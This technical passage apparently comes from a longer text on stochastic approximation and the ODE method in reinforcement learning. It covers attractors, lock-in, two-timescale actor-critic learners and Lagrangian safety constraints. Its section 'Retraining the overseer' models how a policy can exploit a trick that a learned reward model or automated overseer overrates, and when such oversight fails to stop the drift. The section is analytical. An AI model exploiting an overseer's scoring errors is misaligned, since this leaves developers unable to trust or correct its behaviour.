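The same difficulty arises in a standard form of reinforcement learning. Some systems run indefinitely without a reset, and a natural aim for them is to maximize the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, study Q-learning with this aim. The optimality equation is

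q(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄ + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, a′),

where r̄ is the best attainable average reward. Adding the same constant to every entry of a solution gives another solution. To remove this freedom, the learner estimates r̄ by a function f(Q) of its own table, which can simply be one fixed entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

A decision process is weakly communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. An optimal policy may still stay in one part of the environment forever. When two separate parts are equally good and moving between them loses reward, solutions of the average-reward optimality equation can differ by more than a constant.

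One of Wan and colleagues' examples has two states. Staying in either state gives a reward of 1 and moving to the other gives 0, so the best average reward is 1. Let f(Q) be the entry for moving out of state 1. The optimality equation then fixes this entry at 1 and the entry for staying in state 2 at 2. But the entry for staying in state 1 can be any number x from 1 to 3, with x − 1 as the entry for moving out of state 2. The rest points therefore form a line segment. If the rewards were noisy and a run of high rewards raised x from 2 to 2.1, the average update would raise the entry for moving out of state 2 from 1 to 1.1 rather than return x to 2.

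Wan and colleagues prove that the table converges to a connected part of the solution set if the step sizes shrink suitably and the learner updates all entries comparably often. They tested two versions of the algorithm on this problem and on a variant with a third state, running each combination ten times. After 20,000 steps, all 40 runs had reached the solution set.

This does not prove that the table settles at a single solution. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) show that the learner's visits near each of its limit points grow longer without bound, measured in the ODE's time. They point out that this can look like convergence to one point even when the learner does not converge. The path sin(ln(1 + t)) behaves this way. After the start, its first three visits to within 0.1 of zero last about 4.6, 107 and 2,500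 units of time. With steps of 1/n, the total number of updates grows about a hundredfold during even the 4.6-unit visit, and a plot of the parameters over that time would look flat.

Smaller steps can rule this out. Yu and colleagues prove that if the step sizes shrink fast enough relative to how quickly nearby ODE solutions can separate, the table converges to a single solution, which can differ from run to run. In the two-state example, their condition allows steps of 1/(An) for any A above 6. Wan and colleagues used steps of 1/n, which the proof does not cover, though their runs may well converge too. Steps that satisfy the condition also slow learning. After a million updates of an entry, the clock reads less than 2.4 with these steps, compared with about 14.4 with steps of 1/n.

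Drift along the solution set does not reduce the learner's long-run reward. Wan and colleagues prove that, from some time on, every policy that picks the highest entry in each state is optimal, but there can be several such policies. Near x = 1, moving out of state 1 looks as good as staying, so the learner may leave state 1 permanently, and near x = 3 it may leave state 2 instead. If the two states differ in a way the reward does not measure, drift could change the behavior that a safety test was meant to check.

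### Which candidate, how likely and when

The limit-set theorem lists the candidate limit sets, but it does not determine which one occurs, how probable each is, or how long the learner takes to reach it.

In the second circle flow, the top remains on the list even though solutions move away from it on both sides. Pemantle remarks that it is easy to rig a process that converges to such a point. For example, a learner that starts at the top stays there if its noise vanishes at that point. Excluding the top requires further assumptions about the noise, which are part of the study of selection among candidates.

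Step sizes can also affect which candidate becomes the limit set, even when the ODE and the list of candidates stay the same. Benaim considers a learner with two parameters that rotates around the origin at constant speed. The mean field pushes the learner's distance from the origin into the band between 1 and 2. Inside the band the mean field has no radial component, so only bounded noise changes the distance. The candidates are the origin, every circle around it in the band, and every ring made up of such circles. With steps of 1/n^c and c above 1/2, the accumulated noise converges, and the learner settles on one circle, whose radius is random. With c below 1/2, the accumulated noise swings ever more widely, and the learner wanders over the whole band forever.

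Benaim also analyzes a version of the first circle flow in which noise can push the learner off the circle. The whole circle is a candidate limit set in this version, but if the step sizes are ε/n with ε below 1/4, the learner converges to a rest point with probability one.

A limit set describes an infinitely long run, but real training can stop long before the learner's eventual behavior becomes visible. Suppose that, in the first circle flow, noise carries a learner with steps of 1/n to a point 0.01 past the top. The drift then needs about 200 units of clock time to bring it near the bottom, which multiplies the number of updates by roughly 10⁸⁷. In any run that a computer could finish, this learner would appear to have settled at the top.

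## Which outcome is reached: attractors and unstable equilibria

Two results help determine which of the limit-set theorem's candidates a run reaches. The learner has a positive probability of converging to any attractor it can reach. It has probability zero of converging to a rest point that the drift pushes it away from, as long as the noise keeps moving it off that point.

### A learner paired with its copy

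A small coordination problem has both attracting and unstable rest points. A softmax policy-gradient learner has one parameter θ, called a logit, and chooses action a with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and action b otherwise. Its partner is a copy that always has the same θ but draws its action independently. The reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ.

As in the two-action example in the first section, each update adds α(1 − p) times the reward to θ after action a, and subtracts αp times the reward from θ after action b.

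| Outcome | Probability | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose a | p² | +2α(1 − p) |
| Both choose b | (1 − p)² | −αp |
| Mismatch | 2p(1 − p) | 0 |

The average change is αp(1 − p)(2p − (1 − p)), so dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(3p − 1). Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the policy itself follows

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(3p − 1).

The rest points are 0, 1/3 and 1. The drift lowers p when p is below 1/3 and raises it when p is above 1/3. From p = 0.3, the ODE reaches 0.1 after about 25 units of time and 0.01 after about 128. From p = 0.4, it reaches 0.9 after about 16 units and 0.99 after about 66. These nearby starts lead to opposite policies, and one policy earns twice as much as the other.

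Against a partner who chooses a with probability p, action a earns 2p on average and b earns 1 − p, so a is the better reply only when p is above 1/3. Raising the reward for matching on a from 2 to 10 would lower this threshold to 1/11, but no finite reward would remove it, because b is still the better reply to a partner who chooses a rarely enough.

### Attractors and basins

Faure and Roth define an attractor as a nonempty compact invariant set A with a neighborhood U from which solutions approach A uniformly. This means that for every ε > 0, there is a time after which every solution that started in U stays within ε of A. The basin of A is the set of starting points whose solutions stay bounded and have all their limit points in A.

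In the coordination problem, 0 is an attractor with basin 0 ≤ p < 1/3, and 1 is an attractor with basin 1/3 < p ≤ 1. The point 1/3 belongs to neither basin. An attractor must draw in a whole neighborhood. In the clockwise circle flow from the previous section, every solution ends at the top or the bottom, but neither point is an attractor, because solutions that start just past either one move away from it.

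### Attractors that the learner can reach

Faure and Roth call a point attainable if, however late in training, the learner has a positive probability of entering any given neighborhood of it. If the basin of an attractor A contains an attainable point, the learner's limit set lies in A with positive probability. Benaïm proved this for ODEs, and Faure and Roth extended it to discontinuous mean fields.

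The simple version of their theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a compact set and that the noise is bounded, with mean zero given the past. It also assumes that the sum of e^(−c/αₙ) is finite for every c > 0. Steps of 1/n^k satisfy this last condition for any k > 0, but steps of 1/ln n do not, because for c = 1 the terms are 1/n, whose sum is infinite.

The proof first shows that if a path starts in a compact piece of the basin and stays close enough to the ODE over every later time window, it never leaves the basin, and its limit set lies in A. It then shows that late in training, the noise is weak enough for the path to stay this close with positive probability. Attainability ensures that the learner has a positive probability of being in the basin that late.

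Both attractors in the coordination problem are attainable from any start strictly between 0 and 1. Any finite run of matches on a has positive probability, and because the step sizes have an infinite sum, a long enough run raises p above 1/3. Similarly, a long enough run of matches on b lowers p below 1/3. The theorem doesn't give the size of the probability, which can be very small. With steps of 1/n, a learner at p = 0.3 at update 1,000,000 would need about 120,000 consecutive matches on a to pass 1/3 this way.

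### The eigenvalue test

A small deviation d from a rest point changes at a rate of approximately Jd, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the mean field at that point. If all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, small deviations shrink to zero and the rest point is an attractor. If at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, some deviations grow and the rest point is linearly unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive. Economists can apply the same test to the rest points of pricing algorithms in a market.

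With one parameter, the only eigenvalue is the slope of the mean field. One example is an urn that gains a ball of whichever color is the majority among three draws. If x is the fraction of red balls, the mean field is 3x² − 2x³ − x. Its slope is −1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 1/2 at x = 1/2, so the urn has attractors at 0 and 1 and an unstable equilibrium at 1/2.

In the coordination problem, the slope at p = 1/3 is 4/27, or about 0.15, so this point is unstable. The slope is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so the test does not identify these points as attractors, but the sign of the drift nearby shows that they are stable.

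With several parameters, a rest point can be a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. The learner from the previous section that predicts the number 1 by multiplying two weights, u and v, follows du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv). It has a saddle at u = v = 0, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. If both weights start slightly positive, they grow until uv approaches 1. If they start with u = −v, both go to zero under the ODE, and the learner predicts 0 instead of 1.

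### How noise prevents convergence to unstable points

Pemantle gives a theorem for a single parameter updated with steps of size 1/n. If the drift points away from a rest point on both sides, and the noise's average upward and downward pushes near that point each stay between two positive bounds, then the parameter converges to the point with probability zero.

The proof shows that at every update the learner has at least some fixed probability ε of never converging to the point. This is enough because, in any run that does converge there, the probability of convergence given the run's history must approach 1. After update n, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of the order of 1/√n, so there is a fixed chance that it moves the learner that far from the point. From there, the drift pushes the learner further out, and the later noise is too weak to bring it back with certainty.

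The coordination learner meets the noise condition at p = 1/3. There, a match on a raises θ by 4α/3 with probability 1/9, and a match on b lowers it by α/3 with probability 4/9. The average pushes in the two directions are equal and far from zero, so the learner cannot settle at 1/3. Likewise, the majority urn converges to an even split with probability zero.

With more parameters, only noise in the unstable directions helps a learner escape. Suppose the learner with two weights sees noisy targets with a mean of 1. If its prediction falls short of the target by e, u rises by αev and v rises by αeu, so each update multiplies u + v by 1 + αe. A learner that starts with u = −v therefore keeps u + v = 0 whatever the noise, and it converges to the saddle at zero if its steps are small enough. The noise moves it only along the line that leads into the saddle. Independent noise in each weight would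 move it off this line.

Brandière and Duflo (1996), in *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?* (roughly, "Do stochastic algorithms get around traps?"), published a widely used theorem of this type. Raimond and Tarrès (2023), in *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes*, found that its statement and proof needed correcting. Their corrected version still requires enough noise in the unstable directions. It also requires the sum of future systematic errors, such as bias in the updates, to shrink faster than the remaining noise, which means faster than 1/√n for steps of 1/n. *Stochastic optimization with momentum* (2020) extends trap avoidance to algorithms whose ODE changes over time, provided the noise is "omnidirectional enough".

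At some points the drift touches zero without changing sign, as at the top of the clockwise circle flow, so the point attracts from one side and repels from the other. For steps of 1/n, Pemantle reports that the learner converges to such a point with positive probability if the drift on the attracting side has a slope below 1/2 in size, and never does if the slope is above 1/2. With a slope of size k, the distance to the point shrinks like n^(−k), while the remaining noise shrinks like n^(−1/2). When k is below 1/2, the learner can therefore stay too far away for noise to carry it across to the side where the drift leads away. At the top of the circle k = 0, so a learner can end there although the point is not an attractor.

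### When feedback changes the stability of a rest point

How a learner explores can affect whether a rest point is an attractor. In *Learning to Choose with Categories*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2024) study a form of Q-learning that keeps one value for each category of options, such as all Bordeaux wines, and chooses between categories by softmax. Each value is the average reward received from that category. The options and their rewards are fixed, but the learner's preferences affect which members of a category it samples.

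Suppose there are two categories, Bordeaux and one other, and three equally likely menus: one offers only a Bordeaux, one offers only an option from the other category, and one offers both. Options give a reward of 0 when offered alone and 2 when offered together. A learner that nearly always chooses Bordeaux when both are available gets about half its Bordeaux from each of the two menus that include it, so it values Bordeaux at close to 1. It chooses the other category almost only when that is the sole option, so it values that category at about 0. These values lead it to keep choosing Bordeaux, and a preference for the other category would sustain itself in the same way.

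Equal values are also a rest point. The eigenvalue there for the gap between the two values is 4/(9τ) − 1, where τ is the softmax temperature. It is negative when τ is above 0.44, so small preferences fade, and positive when τ is below 0.44, so early experience can tip the learner toward either category. If the rewards are swapped, so that options give a reward of 2 alone and 0 beside a rival, a favored category looks worse than a neglected one, and the learner ends up nearly indifferent. Jehiel and Satpathy prove general versions of both results.

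They also construct three-category problems in which, at every sufficiently low temperature, the only rest point is unstable. The learner then keeps cycling with probability one. Ruling out convergence to an unstable rest point therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner settles at another one.

### Deterministic policies and infinite logits

Every deterministic policy, however bad, is a rest point of softmax policy gradient, because actions the learner never samples contribute nothing to the update and the action it always samples already has probability 1. For the two-action learner from the first section, where A pays 1 and B pays 0, always choosing B is a rest point. The drift leads away from it, but the noise vanishes there too, so Pemantle's theorem doesn't rule out convergence to it, and a separate argument is needed.

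No finite logit produces a deterministic policy. As p approaches 0 or 1, θ goes to minus or plus infinity, which violates the assumption that the parameters stay bounded. One remedy is to analyze p instead of θ, because p always lies between 0 and 1. The curvature of the softmax function adds an error of order α² to the recursion for p, but with Robbins–Monro step sizes these errors have a finite sum.

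Another remedy is an exploration floor. For example, restricting θ to between −4.6 and 4.6 keeps p between about 0.01 and 0.99. The coordination learner then has attractors at 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1. For the two-action learner, the lower limit is not a rest point, because the drift there points upward. The floor therefore eliminates bad deterministic policies that repel the learner, but it keeps slightly noisier versions of those that attract it.

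### Noise early in training

The ODE's outcome changes exactly at p = 1/3, but noise can carry a learner that starts near this boundary to either side. Noise in the first updates matters most, because the steps are largest then and the deviations have longer to grow. Near the boundary, deviations in θ grow like e^(4t/27), so a perturbation at time t has only e^(−4t/27) times the eventual effect of an equal one at the start.

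We can estimate the blur by adding up the noise with these weights. Suppose a learner with steps of 1/n is at p = 0.3 at update 10. Its logit is 0.15 below the boundary, and the remaining weighted noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. In a normal approximation, about one run in seven crosses the boundary and ends at a, although the ODE leads to b. From p = 0.4 at update 10, one or two runs in a hundred end at b. If the learner is at p = 0.3 at update 100, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and fewer than one run in a thousand crosses.

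Two developers who start the same learner from the same parameters can therefore train opposite policies if they use different random seeds. If the start is near the boundary, knowing the ODE exactly would not help them much in predicting the outcome, but they could predict it far better by checking the parameters after a hundred updates.

### Lock-in probability

The lock-in probability is the probability that a learner converges to an attractor, given that it is in the attractor's basin at update n. It depends on the noise still to come, and therefore on

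b(n) = αₙ² + αₙ₊₁² + αₙ₊₂² + …

We can bound the probability that the learner escapes the basin by again dividing the rest of training into windows of fixed ODE time. If the learner starts a window well inside the basin and stays close enough to the ODE solution, it ends the window well inside the basin. It can escape only if the noise in some window exceeds a fixed threshold, so the probability of escape is at most the sum of the probabilities of this happening in each window. As the steps shrink, the noise in each window becomes weaker while the threshold stays the same, so the bound tightens.

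Kamal (2010), in *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation*, cites an earlier result that the failure probability is at most a constant times b(n) if the noise has finite variance. Kamal improves this to a constant times exp(−c/b(n)^(1/4)), for some c > 0, when large values of the noise are exponentially rare. Earlier bounds of this strength required bounded noise. The constants depend on the problem and the bounds hold only for sufficiently large n, so they show how quickly lock-in becomes more likely as n grows but rarely give a usable number for a particular run.

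Suppose the coordination learner has p = 0.5 at update n, so θ = 0. The boundary is at p = 1/3, or θ = −0.69. The drift never lowers θ while p is above 1/3, so the learner can cross only if the noise from then on adds up to −0.69 or less at some point. Each noise term has a variance of at most 0.30, so by Kolmogorov's inequality the probability of crossing is at most 0.62 · b(n).

| Update at which p = 0.5 | Bound with steps of 1/n | Bound with steps of 1/n^0.7 |
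|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 0.6% |

With steps of 1/n, the learner's final policy is settled sooner, but the learner approaches it more slowly. Without further noise, a learner at p = 0.5 at update 100 would reach only about 0.86 by update 1,000,000 with steps of 1/n, compared with 0.997 with steps of 1/n^0.7. A learner tested at update 100 would choose at random, even though with steps of 1/n its final policy is already almost certain.

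Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) derives a lock-in bound for data that arrive as a Markov chain. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) covers discontinuous mean fields, without assuming in advance that the parameters stay bounded. Both papers use shrinking step sizes. With a fixed step size, b(n) is infinite, and a learner may keep switching between attractors.

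*Dynamic social learning under graph constraints* (2020) combines lock-in with the avoidance of unstable points to prove that its process converges to a stable equilibrium with probability one. The coordination learner also ends at 0 or 1 with probability one, because its drift leaves no other possible limits once 1/3 is excluded. Which one it reaches is random, but the developer can affect the odds through the starting policy, the rewards and the size of the early steps.

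## Learning at two speeds

So far, each learner has used a single step size for all its parameters. Many learners instead make two coupled updates with different step sizes. For example, one update may change the policy while the other changes the value estimates that guide the policy, or a penalty that keeps the policy within a safety limit. If one update is much faster than the other, the ODE method can treat them almost separately.

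### The two-timescale theorem

Let x be the slow parameters and y the fast ones, with mean fields h and g:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + βₙ (h(xₙ, yₙ) + noise)

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + αₙ (g(xₙ, yₙ) + noise)

The ratio βₙ/αₙ must go to zero. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* gives αₙ = 1/n^(2/3) and βₙ = 1/n as an example. Between updates 10,000 and 20,000, the slow steps add up to about 0.7 and the fast steps to about 17. By update 1,000,000, the fast steps are 100 times larger than the slow ones.

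In the time that y needs to settle, x barely moves, so y follows dy/dt = g(x, y) with x frozen. Suppose this ODE leads to a single point Y(x). On the slow clock, y then stays close to Y(x), and x follows the reduced ODE

dx/dt = h(x, Y(x)).

Borkar proved the basic theorem in 1997. As Borkar restates it in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024), the theorem requires both updates to meet the usual conditions on the mean field, step sizes and noise, and the parameters to stay bounded. The crucial new condition is that, for each frozen x, the fast ODE has exactly one stable point Y(x), which attracts every solution, and that Y(x) is a Lipschitz function of x. If the reduced ODE also has a single point x⋆ that attracts every solution, then with probability one the slow parameters converge to x⋆ and the fast parameters converge to Y(x⋆).

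A programmer could get the same result with nested loops, by running the fast update almost to convergence before each slow update, but the two-timescale scheme avoids that wait.

### One rest point, three fates

An actor-critic learner has an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which holds value estimates that the actor uses. In a linear caricature, x is the actor's distance from its best setting, y is the critic's estimate of that distance, and r is the critic's speed relative to the actor's:

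dx/dt = x − 2y, dy/dt = r(x − y).

For a frozen x, the critic settles at y = x. The reduced ODE is therefore dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, so x converges to zero. The two-timescale theorem guarantees this convergence if r grows without limit. If r stays fixed, we must analyze both equations together. Their matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (r, −r), so its trace is 1 − r and its determinant is −r + 2r = r. A two-variable linear system is stable exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, which here means r > 1.

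| r | Trace | Determinant | Eigenvalues | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | Spirals outward |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ±i | Cycles forever |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | Spirals in to zero |
| 100 | −99 | 100 | −1.02 and −98 | Nearly follows the reduced ODE |

The actor's drift pushes x away from zero, and only the critic's estimate, y, counteracts it. A positive x keeps growing whenever y is less than half of x. If the critic is slow, y lags too far behind x to stop this growth.

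The goal does not depend on r. The actor follows the gradient of f(x, y) = 2xy − y² − x²/2 downward, and the critic follows it upward. Once the critic has settled, f equals x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The system is a rescaled part of an example in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020). Fiez and Ratliff prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a rest point of such a game is stable at all speed ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. This is a point that is locally best for one player, given that the other player will respond optimally.

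A finite ratio can therefore be enough for convergence, but the threshold depends on the problem. The limit-set theorem still covers a learner with a fixed ratio, because its two updates form one joint ODE. That ODE depends on the ratio r, so the objective and the rest points alone are not enough to predict whether the learner converges or diverges.

### Actors and critics

Real actor-critic learners are not always this fragile. When the policy is fixed and the critic stores its values in a table, the critic's ODE has one stable point, the policy's true values. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) explain in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that a learner with a fast critic imitates policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

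In the engine problem, suppose the policy never replaces an engine. Once the critic has converged, its estimated values are 2 for a worn engine and 3.45 for a good one. Replacing a worn engine is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45 = 2.61, which is more than 2, so the actor's updates make replacement more likely.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also reverse the speeds, so that the actor learns faster than the critic. The actor then settles on the best actions for the critic's current estimates before those estimates change much. This imitates value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimates under the actions that currently look best. If the estimates start at zero, keeping a worn engine (0.2) looks better than replacing it (−0.5). After one round of updates, the estimates are 1 for a good engine and 0.2 for a worn one, and replacing the worn engine (0.40) already looks better than keeping it (0.38).

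Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the reversed version gets arbitrarily close to the optimal values if the bound on the logits is large enough. In tests with up to 10,000 states, it did about as well as the usual order. The same reversal fails in the linear example because the actor there grows without limit when the critic is frozen, whereas a tabular actor with bounded logits settles.

These guarantees describe behavior in the limit. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) gave the first bounds on how many samples the usual order needs. The method also extends to more than two speeds. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), the distribution over the environment's states settles first, then the critic, then the actor. An environment that changes slowly in response to the policy would add an even slower layer. Relative speed also matters for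 actor-critic learners that set prices in a market.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward among policies whose average safety cost stays under a limit. A common method subtracts λ × (cost − limit) from the reward and adjusts the penalty weight λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(cost − limit)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The policy now learns faster than λ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that convergence proofs have relied on this difference in speed, which means the learner may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

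Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, test such methods on a problem with one state and two actions. Restated in terms of a safety cost, the risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe action has neither, and the cost limit is 0.3. The best policy therefore takes the risky action 30% of the time. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the risky action is worth 1 − λ, so the learner should always take it if λ is below 1 and never if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the value the learner needs, all policies are equally good, so the uniqueness condition fails.

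Suppose the policy switches as soon as λ crosses 1. λ rises at a rate of 0.7β while the policy takes the risky action and falls at 0.3β while it takes the safe one, so λ can hover around 1 only if the policy takes the risky action 30% of the time. Averaged over time, the policy meets the limit exactly, but at no point is it close to the best policy. A developer who stopped training at a random moment would have a 30% chance of deploying a policy that always takes the risky action.

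A softmax policy changes smoothly, but it cycles as well. Let p be the probability of the risky action, θ its logit, and ε the relative speed of the price. Then

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − λ), dλ/dt = ε(p − 0.3).

At the rest point (p = 0.3, λ = 1), the trace is zero for every ε. The solutions around the rest point are closed loops. Slowing the price only lengthens each lap, from about 30 units of time at ε = 1 to about 300 at ε = 0.01. Since λ returns to its starting value after each lap, p must average 0.3 over the lap, unless λ hits zero on the way.

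Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for a learner that always uses a best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers, which weight the constraints. With probability one, its long-run averages meet all the constraints, and its expected reward is nearly optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy at any particular update would meet the constraints if the learner kept using it. In one of their examples, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and the policy updates gradually. The multiplier for one region passed its threshold around training run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around run 390,000. The delay let the multiplier overshoot and made the temporary violations larger.

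Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the Lagrange multipliers as an input, and to keep adjusting the multipliers after deployment. Another option is to save every policy from training and draw one at random. Lu and colleagues point out that the constraint then holds only on average over the draws, so the policy drawn may violate it badly.

Other remedies make the policy itself converge. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, gives each price a single best policy. With a bonus of weight τ, the trace in the two-action problem becomes −0.21τ, so the cycles die out. For τ = 0.1, the oscillation near the rest point disappears only if the price changes at least 400 times more slowly than the policy. Lu and colleagues also regularize the price, and prove that the final policy comes within an error e of the best after roughly 1/e^3.5 policy updates, so halving the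 error takes about eleven times as many updates.

A policy can converge without strong timescale separation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves this for methods in which both updates have the same timescale, with either regularization or "optimistic" gradients, which extrapolate from earlier ones.

Because λ adds up past violations, it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues correct for this lag by adding two terms from control engineering to the penalty, one proportional to the current violation and one based on how fast the cost is changing. In the two-action problem, adding k(p − 0.3) to the penalty gives a trace of −0.044k and leaves the rest point unchanged. In simulated robot tasks, their controller damped the oscillations and reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning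 by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes this controller. The problem is harder when a neural network learns a separate penalty for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to stabilize learning in that case.

### When the fast part has several end states

Borkar also derives a weaker version of the theorem for cases where the fast ODE lacks a single stable point. The slow part then follows a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point rather than one. The set contains every average direction that the fast part's possible long-run behaviors could produce. In the two-action problem at λ = 1, the price may move at any rate from −0.3ε to 0.7ε. If the logits are bounded and the price becomes ever slower relative to the policy, the inclusion still implies that λ converges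 to 1, but it does not determine the policy. Borkar calls it an open challenge to find a rule that selects among the fast part's possible behaviors.

Several end states can also keep the slow part moving forever. Take

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = r(x + y − y³).

When x is held fixed between about −0.38 and 0.38, y has one positive and one negative stable value. While y is positive, x falls. When x passes −0.38, the positive stable value disappears and y drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. Then x rises until it reaches 0.38, where y jumps back to a positive value. Making y even faster sharpens the jumps but doesn't end the cycle.

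### Correlated data without a cap

Earlier proofs that two-speed learners stay bounded required independent data, a cap on the parameters or limits on how the two parts interact. In *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove boundedness and convergence for data from a Markov chain, without these restrictions. They extend Borkar and Meyn's method of studying the ODE far from zero. Their new step is to bound the fast parameters by the largest slow parameters seen so far, instead of the current ones.

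They also reject a 2025 proof of a similar claim because it relies on the inference that parameters with a bounded mean square must be bounded. This inference fails for a parameter that equals √n with probability 1/n at update n and zero otherwise. Its mean square is always 1, but if the draws are independent, it exceeds any bound infinitely often.

Their main application is temporal-difference learning with gradient correction (TDC), a method for off-policy learning. The off-policy example with one weight w diverged because dw/dt = 0.2w. In its simplest form, TDC adds a correction weight v:

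dw/dt = 0.2w − 2.7v, dv/dt = r(0.2w − 2.5v).

For a frozen w, the correction settles at v = 0.08w, and the reduced ODE is dw/dt = −0.016w, so the weight now shrinks. The joint system has trace 0.2 − 2.5r and determinant 0.04r. It is therefore stable for any r above 0.08, and the correction could even be slower than the main weight. But convergence is very slow. With slow steps of 1/n, the reduced ODE removes only about a fifth of the error in the first million updates.

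Mahadevan and colleagues prove convergence for the version with eligibility traces, which can grow without bound. Their theorem still requires the fast variable to have one stable point for each fixed value of the slow variable, and the long-run distribution of the data must not depend on the parameters. TDC meets the second condition because a separate, fixed policy collects the data. An ordinary actor-critic learner does not, because its data change whenever its policy changes. Their paper leaves actor-critic methods to future work. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* and Borkar's 2024 paper allow the data to depend on the parameters, but their two-timescale results assume boundedness.

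### Retraining the overseer

A reward model is a network that learns from human ratings to score a policy's outputs. If developers freeze the reward model, an ODE with one speed can describe how the policy learns. If they keep collecting ratings of new outputs and retraining the reward model, they add a second update that is coupled to the policy's. An automated overseer that learns to catch misbehavior while the policy trains also adds a coupled update.

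The linear actor-critic example can serve as a rough model. Let x be how far the policy has drifted towards a trick that the overseer overrates, and y how much of this drift the overseer has learned to recognize:

dx/dt = ax − by, dy/dt = r(x − y).

Here a is the rate at which the trick spreads when nothing counteracts it, and b is the strength of the correction. The trace is a − r and the determinant is r(b − a), so the drift dies out only if the overseer learns faster than the trick spreads (r > a) and the correction outweighs the incentive (b > a). If b is less than a, even instant retraining won't stop the drift. A real overseer has many parameters, and a developer would have to measure these rates, which may change during training.

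The two-timescale theorem applies with a fast overseer only if the overseer settles on a single set of scores for each frozen policy, which is doubtful for a neural network. Ratings of the policy's current outputs provide little information about outputs it almost never produces, so two overseers could fit the same ratings and later push the policy in different directions. Regularization might restore uniqueness in simple cases, as the entropy bonus does for the constrained learner. Otherwise, the relevant result is Borkar's differential inclusion, which may allow many outcomes.

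If the overseer learns slowly, the policy can exploit errors in outdated scores before retraining corrects them. As with the constrained learner, the result can be a cycle in which behavior is acceptable on average but bad for long stretches. If the two learn at comparable speeds, neither has time to settle, and the developers would have to analyze the joint system at the ratio of speeds they use.

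A better-studied relative of this setup is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Fiez and Ratliff prove that with a suitable penalty on the discriminator's gradients, the desired rest point is locally stable at any speed ratio, assuming, roughly, that the generator can match the real data. In their experiments on two image datasets, the ratio still had a large effect on performance. If raters consistently overrate some behavior, an overseer trained on their ratings will reward it too, even once fully settled, and no speed ratio can fix this.

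## Learners that switch actions abruptly

The ODE method needs a continuous mean field, but epsilon-greedy action selection usually makes it discontinuous. When the estimated values of two actions cross, the action probabilities jump instead of changing smoothly as they do under softmax. The learner then starts to visit different states and try different actions, so the average update can change direction abruptly.

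Let x be action A's estimate minus action B's. Suppose training lowers x at a rate of 2 when x is positive and raises it at a rate of 1 when x is negative or zero. The ODE with these rates has no solution that starts at zero. The path can't stay at zero, because its slope there would have to be 1. It can't rise, because x falls wherever it is positive, and it can't fall, because x rises wherever it is negative. Yet x still converges to zero when the learner's step sizes shrink over time.

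### Mixing the directions at a jump

A differential inclusion solves this problem by allowing a set of directions at each point:

dθ/dt ∈ h(θ).

A solution is a continuous path whose direction belongs to h(θ) at almost every moment. The usual way to build h, due to the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, is to collect the values of the mean field in a small ball around θ, add all their weighted averages, and shrink the ball to a point. Where the mean field is continuous, h(θ) contains only the field's value at θ. At a jump, it contains every weighted average of the directions on the two sides. In the example, h(0) is the interval from −2 to 1, which contains zero, so x = 0 is now a rest point.

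The mixture also describes what the learner does there. With a step size of 0.03 and no noise, the learner repeats three updates:

| x before | Action ahead | Change | x after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A | −0.06 | −0.05 |
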